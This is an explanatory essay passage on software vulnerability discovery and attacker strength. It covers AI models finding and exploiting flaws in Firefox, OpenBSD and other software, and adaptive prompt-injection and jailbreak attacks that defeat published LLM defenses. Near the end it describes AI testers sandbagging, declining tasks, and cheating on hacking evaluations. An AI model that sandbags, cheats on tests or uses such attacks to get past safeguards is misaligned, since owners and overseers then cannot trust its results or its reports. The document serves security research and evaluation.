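The remaining difference between RAND and *Taking Stock* probably comes more from which flaws they studied than from how they counted them. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report, often in products whose makers pay for reports. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which suggests that many people were looking in the same places at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, for instance, went unnoticed for about three years before two groups found it within days of each other. RAND studied flaws that professionals had turned into working exploits and kept secret. A strong attacker's collection is likely to resemble RAND's, so RAND's lower rate is more relevant for owners who fear such an attacker.

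A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools, which provide a little direct evidence about such a collection. The tools used five serious vulnerabilities, and Herr and colleagues say that somebody else had previously discovered only one of them. They warn against relying on the resulting 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

### Whether flaws ever run out

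All these estimates assume that the number of flaws is limited, or at least that flaws get harder to find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more flaws left to find. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Whether a program can ever break a security rule is such a property, so no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in every program.

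Spring argues that these theorems still apply in practice, even though real computers have limited memory. A program connected to a network can receive unlimited input, and even a modest isolated program has far too many possible states for anyone to search. He concludes that owners should put more effort into distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack, while continuing to write careful code. Others disagree about the supply of vulnerabilities. Spring quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks they are scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the world market.

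Spring's practical advice is sensible, but his conclusion is stronger than the theorems justify. They show that no single method works for all programs, not that any particular program has a flaw. A person can check some ten-line programs completely. The number of remaining flaws also depends on whether one counts inputs or repairs. A single faulty line may let an unlimited number of inputs break a security rule, yet one repair stops them all. An owner wants to know how many repairs are left, and that number could be small.

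His better argument is based on the definition of a vulnerability. A flaw is a vulnerability only if it breaks a security policy, and policies differ between organizations and change over time. A server that answers address queries from anyone on the Internet is working properly in one company and dangerously misconfigured in another. A list of vulnerabilities that is complete today could therefore be incomplete next year, even if the code does not change.

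Even if a system had an endless supply of flaws, their number would make no difference to the owner if an attacker needed a thousand years to find the next one. The risk depends on how long the next flaw takes to find, which depends on who is searching. By 2026 the searchers included AI systems, which were finding old flaws in software that people had been testing for years.

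## What AI systems found in software people had already tested

In 2026, AI systems searched some of the world's most heavily tested programs for flaws. This was close to a natural experiment, because the programs had changed little since the year before but the tester was much stronger. If years of testing had left few flaws, the AI systems should have found few.

### Firefox

In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser. In February 2026 it received a first batch of bug reports from Anthropic, which had searched Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, say that Anthropic reported 112 bugs, all of them real. Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The system gives a model one source file, asks it to find a bug there,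 and lets it write and run tests to check possible bugs.

Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 security bugs a month in February and March. In April, after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, it fixed 423. At its 2025 rate, fixing that many would have taken about 17 months.

| How the bugs fixed in April came to light | Number |
|---|---|
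| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug requires unusual steps from the victim, and a low-severity bug does little harm. Among the bugs Mozilla has described, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

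According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 271 vulnerabilities were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla therefore found at most 27 in that release, so presumably most of the 112 bugs in the first batch either were not vulnerabilities or were fixed in other releases.

Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's bugs. Its system was still searching only selected files and functions. In November, Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 CVEs (publicly numbered vulnerabilities), according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Mozilla often puts many bugs under one CVE, so this is not evidence of a decline from 271. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs.

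### Old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and OpenSSL

Mythos Preview also found a flaw from 1998 in OpenBSD, the operating system whose flaws Ozment and Schechter had counted. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It combined two mistakes in the code, neither of which did any harm in normal use.

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the 1998 flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. The whole search took two days, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*.

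If every flaw had a 50% chance of being found in each 2.6-year period, roughly the median wait in Ozment and Schechter's study, only about 1 in 1,300 would survive for 27 years. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was therefore probably much harder to notice than a typical one, or was somewhere hardly anyone looked. Niels Provos, who wrote the code as a doctoral student, favors the second explanation. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that most hackers wouldn't have examined the code because they would have assumed others had already examined it closely. Bramah's lock went unpicked for a long time for much the same reason.

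Extensive testing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame, but one of its tables can only hold numbers up to 65,535. Real frames have a handful of sections, so a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce one with enough to trigger the flaw. Fuzzers had also missed one of the Firefox bugs for years, because triggering it took a table with more than 65,535 rows. A tester who reads the code can see such a limit and build a file that exceeds it.

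For a fuzzer, these flaws were much like the hidden ones in the 100-flaw example. Human reviewers could have found them by reading the code, as the AI did, but people can't read all of it with the same care. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs. So the AI used a different method from the fuzzers, but its main advantage over people may have been that it could read code carefully almost everywhere. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several vulnerabilities besides the 16-year-old one, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to use in an attack.

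These results didn't depend on one company's model. In January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL published 12 new vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE says its AI system found all 12. One was rated high, one moderate and ten low, and three dated from 1998 to 2000. The maintainers decide which reports count as vulnerabilities, so this is better evidence than a company's count of its own discoveries. A human researcher also reported one of the 12, but 33 days after AISLE.

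### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 organizations search their software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 that they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the Internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with limited help from Anthropic, had checked 28% of these (1,752). They judged 1,587 to be real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. One of the real flaws, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker set up a perfect imitation of a bank's website.

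Checkers had examined less than 8% of the 23,019 findings, and 91% of those they examined were real. Anthropic projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That projection is reasonable only if the unchecked findings are as accurate as the checked ones.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public figures in May, so readers can compare them with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

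| Open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate therefore shows that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist, but it is weak evidence of how many of the bugs are new or important. 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

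In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) praised the discoveries but complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. His complaint was fair at the time. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later confirm that it didn't change the details, but they can't judge the finding until Anthropic reveals it.

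*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, two of which attackers are known to have used. It counts only 217 fixes, from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's list, while Anthropic's own total is 629. It also treats more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic defines those duplicates as cases in which its models reported the same flaw twice.

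Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks VulnCheck is partly right but points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's figures. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* puts the project's total at more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The open-source scan would be a small part of that total, but the editorial doesn't explain who verified the vulnerabilities.

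Microsoft published fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase.

### Classified government systems

The least detailed evidence concerns the US government's secret systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a test with the intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, but the agency declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified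 US Government Systems, Official Says*.

Finding a flaw is very different from breaking in, so the two accounts shouldn't be merged. Outsiders can't tell whether the model beat good testers or merely reached systems that had received little attention without knowing which systems it searched, what access it had, and how people had tested those systems before.

### One AI system after another

Most of these cases compare AI with people and fuzzers. Comparing one AI system with the next is more useful for the future, and radare2, an open-source program for examining compiled software, provides such a comparison. It has more than a million lines of code, and its main author, who calls himself pancake, maintains it largely alone as a hobby. He had tested it for years with fuzzers and automated code analysis tools.

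Early in 2026, pancake used OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives defenders access to the company's models, and fixed all the bugs it found. In October he signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and two weeks later he received 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the problem. He says in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he could test every report and found no false alarms.

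He then used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to fix the flaws and search for similar ones nearby. One report could lead to four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, though these include duplicates and problems that would need a broad redesign.

The repaired program of early 2026 was still far from clean. But the two searches aren't a fair comparison of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. The code may have changed between them, and pancake thinks the instructions he wrote with an OpenAI model helped Anthropic's scanner find obscure flaws. His later searches also started from hundreds of known bugs, which are excellent clues to where similar ones might be.

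The same service produced very different results for curl, a data-transfer tool. Of 34 published reports, curl's developers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described low-severity ones. They had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against Anthropic's high rate of real findings, but a report can describe a real bug that curl's developers don't consider a security problem.

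The low yield is better news for curl. AISLE had already reported more than 30 problems there, including five that received CVEs, and the developers had fixed many of them before Anthropic's scan. Those fixes may have removed much of what a later system could find. Earlier AI testing clearly didn't lead to the same result in radare2, so a maintainer can't assume that one thorough AI scan will be enough.

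### Defenses that worked

The searches also gave some defenses a harder test than they had faced before. Firefox froze its prototypes in response to attacks that human researchers had invented. The AI models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox this way and failed, even though they found hundreds of other bugs. Freezing the prototypes therefore probably blocks more than the particular attacks that prompted it.

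After a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the worst flaw Mythos Preview had found would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers apart, but could not turn it into a working attack.

A stronger tester might still find a different way around the frozen prototypes, or finish the attack on the cloud program.

Projects in which a scan found nothing are much harder to identify. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May and had sent reports to 680 by November. The rest aren't necessarily free of flaws, since outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the suspected flaws. Nobody has published a list of the programs that AI systems searched thoroughly without success, so a typical search probably finds less than the well-known cases suggest.

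### Skill, effort and tools

This natural experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tester's skill, because other things also changed in 2026. Mozilla says that better models and better ways of using them both contributed to its results. It ran many searches at once, and more than 100 people contributed code to the project. In April, outside reports and Mozilla's older methods turned up about 78 bugs, roughly three times the monthly total for all methods in 2025. Some of the outsiders may have used AI too, but people were clearly also paying more attention to Firefox.

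An internal Anthropic test better separates skill from effort. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects that Google's public fuzzing service tests. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 got beyond grade 2 only once, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs. Extra runs can't explain the difference because each model had one run per starting point, though each Mythos Preview run may have used more computing.

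The number of bugs found doesn't show how many an attacker could use. Mozilla generally rates a bug without first writing an exploit for it. It treats certain kinds of memory error as exploitable and spends its time fixing them. That is sensible for a defender, but 180 high-rated bugs are not 180 ways to take over someone's computer, because one bug is rarely enough by itself.

Anthropic measured this step separately by giving its models a set of bugs already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These exploits attacked the engine without the browser's other defenses, but in a separate case Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser to escape both sandboxes around the browser. A judgment that a bug is too hard to exploit therefore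 also depends on who tested it. Software owners who left a bug unfixed in 2025 for that reason may need to reassess it.

Attackers have so far used very few of the new discoveries. Hackaday reports that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. Some of the others were probably harmless, and owners fixed some in time. Most attackers also don't need new flaws, since they can get in with stolen passwords or old, unpatched bugs. The list can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, so it is weak evidence about the most capable attackers.

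Some of the most impressive numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. More than 100 security experts told the US government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", SecurityWeek reported. The letter opposed restrictions on Anthropic's models, so the experts had a motive to play down the danger. If they are right, though, owners have more reason to worry, because attackers could get similar results from models that are easier to obtain.

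### What the next tester might find

The searches show that a long history of testing was much weaker evidence of security than many people thought. Firefox, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and OpenSSL had all satisfied capable testers, yet each contained flaws that an AI system could find within weeks or less. Some of the earlier testers lacked a suitable method, and others had one but never applied it to the flawed code. In either case, their clean results were evidence only about attackers much like themselves.

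No one can calculate what share of the flaws the AI systems found, because the total is unknown. If Firefox had 300 undiscovered security bugs before Mythos Preview found 271 of them, only 29 remained, but 2,729 remained if it had 3,000. The count of 271 fits either total, but a stronger tester would easily find more bugs only in the second case.

The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say that other researchers have independently found a number of bugs that AI tools had already identified. If researchers published how often separate searches find the same bugs, software owners could use the capture-recapture method to estimate how many flaws remain, apart from those that none of the searches can find.

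Even the same model can find something new on a second search, because its runs differ. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the old OpenBSD flaw. A search of 1,000 runs would then miss it 37% of the time. If the owner's search missed it, an attacker who paid for another 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of finding it. If the owner paid for 3,000 runs instead, about $60,000 at Anthropic's price, the chance of missing it would fall to 5%.

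That calculation works for an attacker with the same model because the chance per run stays the same. The next model's chance could be 1 in 10, and it might find flaws that today's model never would. The owner can still fix everything the current model reports, so that no later attacker can use those flaws, and keep the search system ready for the next model. Mozilla did this with Opus 4.6 and could start using Mythos Preview as soon as it had access.

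## Experiments that vary the attacker's strength

In the AI searches of 2026, the testers' skill changed at the same time as their tools, budgets and attention. An experiment can separate these by keeping the defense the same and changing only the attacker. Most such experiments use AI models or simulated networks as targets, because researchers can attack them thousands of times and score every attempt. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or target tasks in which an attack works. Each study chooses which unit to count, and that choice greatly affects the rate.

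### Twelve defenses and better attackers

The early experiments tested image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. An attacker can make such a program give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers published many defenses, and other researchers kept breaking them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defenses from a leading conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, although the designers of those defenses had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

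Nasr and colleagues did the same in October 2025 for 12 published defenses of language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get help that the model's developer forbids. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email or file for someone else's AI system to follow. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense.

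Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. Some attacks used the model's internal values, some used an attacking model that learned from the scores its attempts received, and some used a search in which a language model kept rewriting earlier attempts. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time against these attacks. For one defense, which trains a model to ignore injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96%.

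The table shows the prompt-injection results for six of the defenses, each protecting two models. The fixed attack is a standard text that is not tailored to the defense, and the adaptive attack is the automated search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
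| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it couldn't show whether any of the defenses helped. The adaptive search showed that Spotlighting, which marks the text a model should trust, gave GPT-5 Mini some protection and Gemini almost none. PIGuard, a filter, protected Gemini best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

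The attacker's knowledge also mattered. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same suspicious actions. Against a third model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with the published design. Testers who didn't know the design would have overestimated MELON's security.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that the search found, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The weaknesses these attacks exploited were therefore like the easy or slow flaws in the 100-flaw example, not the hidden ones. The original testers could have found them by aiming known methods at the defenses themselves.

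However, the 12 defenses are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection would be certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but because they were left out, the study does not show that a good enough attacker can defeat every defense.

### One attempt or one target

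People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once, so this isn't quite a comparison of human skill with machine skill. The best of the three individuals who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

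The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on whether it is calculated per submission or per challenge. In the MELON scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini with no defense, and 0.4% succeeded when it had MELON. A developer could truthfully publish the 0.4% figure even though someone succeeded in every one of the contest's 40 challenges, which is a success rate of 100% per challenge.

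Contest figures are also noisy. The share of successful submissions against another Gemini model was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how hard they tried.

Larger contests had similar results. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran the event. They succeeded many times against every model, but the success rate per chat was 1.5% for the most resistant model and 6.5% for the least resistant. If each chat is an independent try, an attacker with a 1.5% success rate needs about 46 chats for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per chat therefore helps mainly against attackers who give up quickly or attackers the owner can detect and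 lock out.

### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. They learn from examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private test of an early version, in which attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Graders counted an answer only if it covered enough of a list of topics, so extracting fragments didn't count as success.

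In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions to get past. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

The public result doesn't prove that the public attackers were stronger. If people find a universal jailbreak about once in 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test has a 44% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, the private test could only show that the rate was below about one in 1,000 hours, and the public rate was well below that. The tests also used different versions, because the early one refused too many harmless requests for normal use.

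Anthropic has since replaced the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute and judges each answer in the context of the conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, the research group FAR.AI and paid attackers tried to break various versions of it. In more than 1,700 hours, no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

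The month after that paper appeared, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Hours of human effort are a poor measure of how well a system resists such a technique.

### One simulated network, successive models

AISI has also kept a target fixed while the attackers improved. The target is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the attacker starts without login details and has to steal them and move from machine to machine. The aim is to copy sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*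 (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

Each model in the table had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Attacker in 2026 | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | – | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
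| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the later one from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it performed well below the most capable American models, which by then averaged 28.5 steps.

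A tester who had used only Opus 4.6 and recorded only complete attacks would have reported none, and that result would have been out of date within about two months, when another model completed an attack. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the steps on average, which gave some warning. Owners should therefore ask how far the failed attacks got as well as whether any succeeded.

Ten runs are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well be stronger than the first, since it also completed a second network that no model had finished before, but calling it twice as strong would be a guess.

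Here, too, attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying again. A 10% chance per run gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the staff. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

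The simulated network was built to contain a way in, and AISI knows every step of it. Success there shows that an attacker can find and combine flaws of known kinds without help. It gives no direct evidence about flaws that the network's designers wouldn't recognize.

The experiment does give owners some idea of who will have these abilities next. AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through the network as Claude Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, it was about four months behind the leading models. An owner who tests with the best closed model may therefore see what attackers could download some months later. However, AISI warns that open models may not repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

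### A curve for the attacker's advantage

Results like AISI's show that stronger attackers do better, but predicting how much better requires many attackers of measured strength. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. Each attacker tried to get the target to answer 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request under each of four methods that imitate human jailbreakers. The researchers had first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse to work on such requests. A pair's score was the share of requests that succeeded under its best method.

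To measure strength, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They compared odds instead of subtracting one test score from the other. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds is its capability. The capability gap is then

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)),

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's. For each target, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds that an attack succeeds:

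ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *p* is the success rate, *k* is how strongly the gap affects success against that target, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equal. When the success rate is plotted as a percentage, this line becomes an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, where the attacker is too weak to have much chance, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again at the top, where the attacker almost always succeeds.

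Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 0.60 on the test, and its fitted values are *k* = 1.54 and *b* = 1.23. These give the following predictions.

| Attacker's test score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 98% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the strongest attacker in the study scored only 0.62.

The curve fits some targets much better than others. It accounts for 82% of the variation in success rates against the open model Qwen 2.5 32B and 68% against Llama 3.3 70B, but only 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% against OpenAI's o3. Those two were among the most capable targets, so the curve is least reliable for the models people most want predictions about.

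Four early Llama models don't follow the general pattern. Llama 2 7B's curve gives the study's best attacker a success rate of only about 12%. The model scored about 0.21, and the curves for most other targets suggest that a strong attacker could break a model with that score almost every time. Panfilov and colleagues think training explains the difference. The Llama 2 models tend to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B was apparently trained against attacks. So a developer can move a model well away from the trend, at least for attacks like these.

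### What the curve predicts for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast the success of human testers. They assumed that a person's MMLU-Pro score stays at 0.898 while the models improve. On that assumption, people become less successful as models overtake them.

If the forecast is right, a human team's failure to break a model will become weaker evidence of the model's security with each new generation of models. When a team would almost certainly find nothing even if the model had serious weaknesses, its failure gives the model's owner little information. But attacking a model is different from answering exam questions, and human attackers learn from one another's discoveries. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants broke systems based on GPT-5 that the automated search often failed to break.

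CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also found that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to attack. More than 400 people made over 250,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against all 13. Gray Swan's results were also mixed, with attacks working in 2.4% of chats with GPT-4o but 4.2% of chats with o3-mini, a later model built for harder reasoning.

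CAISI found that attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common. Testers could therefore rank attacks by the most resistant model each one has worked on, without relying on a general-knowledge exam. An owner learns very little from seeing a system resist attacks that also fail on most other systems.

### An attacker nobody has yet

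In principle, a curve of this kind could be used to estimate how often an attacker stronger than any available would succeed, which an ordinary test does not show. The owner would test one system against several attackers of known strength, fit a curve to their success rates, and extend it to the stronger attacker. To check the method, the owner could fit the curve without the strongest available attacker's result and see how well it predicts that result.

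Panfilov and colleagues did something similar with targets. Their curve, fitted to results from the Qwen 2.5 models, predicted fairly well how often attacks would succeed against newer closed models. But every attacker in the study was less capable than those closed models. The check therefore supports extending the curve to stronger targets, while an owner who fears a stronger attacker has to extend it to stronger attackers.

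Another weakness is that attackers' strength is measured by their general knowledge, which could easily differ from their skill at attacking. Their success was most closely linked to their scores on the test's social science questions, which may reflect an ability to persuade, and less closely to their scores on its science and engineering questions. Attacking a browser or a chip would surely take different skills. Special training could also turn a modest model into an excellent attacker without changing its exam score, though Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

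An attack's success depends on the method as well as the model using it. When Panfilov and colleagues compared their four methods, the better ones moved the whole curve, so that attackers succeeded against stronger targets. All four methods imitate what people already do. A method that works differently could move the curve again, and more measurements with these four would not show how far.

AISI's estimates of past progress show how extrapolation can go wrong even when the target and the measure stay the same. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially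 exceeded both trends. AISI says that the curve it fits to past results is not a prediction. An owner who had planned for next year's attacker by extrapolating the November trend would have had to revise the plan twice within about six months.

The curve is still useful even if its exact prediction is wrong. If success rises steeply from the weakest attacker to the strongest one available, a slightly better attacker will probably do much more damage. A flat line near zero is harder to interpret. The defense may be strong, or every attacker so far may have been too weak to reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

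### AI testers that do less than they can

Testers can also underestimate an attacker that is already available. AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures task length, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 was completely reliable on five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated network, models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money could let them continue.

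The instructions and tools given to a model also affect how well it performs. AISI used a simple setup to measure task length and made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance. Panfilov and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the attacking model didn't follow the required format. That rule is fair for comparing models as they are, but an attacker could fix the format in an afternoon.

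Testers who don't read the logs can't tell a model's refusal to attack from a defense that held. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again. In one experiment on the AES cipher, a model at first declined on the grounds that the task was hopeless.

A model might also withhold what it finds. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and Panfilov and colleagues expect it to become a bigger problem as AI systems take over testing from people. AISI has studied ten methods of detecting it. Owners can also plant a few flaws and check whether the model reports them, as DARPA did to score its contestants. This catches a tester that is careless, badly instructed or not trying. It would not catch one that recognizes the planted flaws and reports only those, so it makes sense to also test with a second model from another developer.

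Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers need to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

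## Ciphers and hash functions under years of public attack

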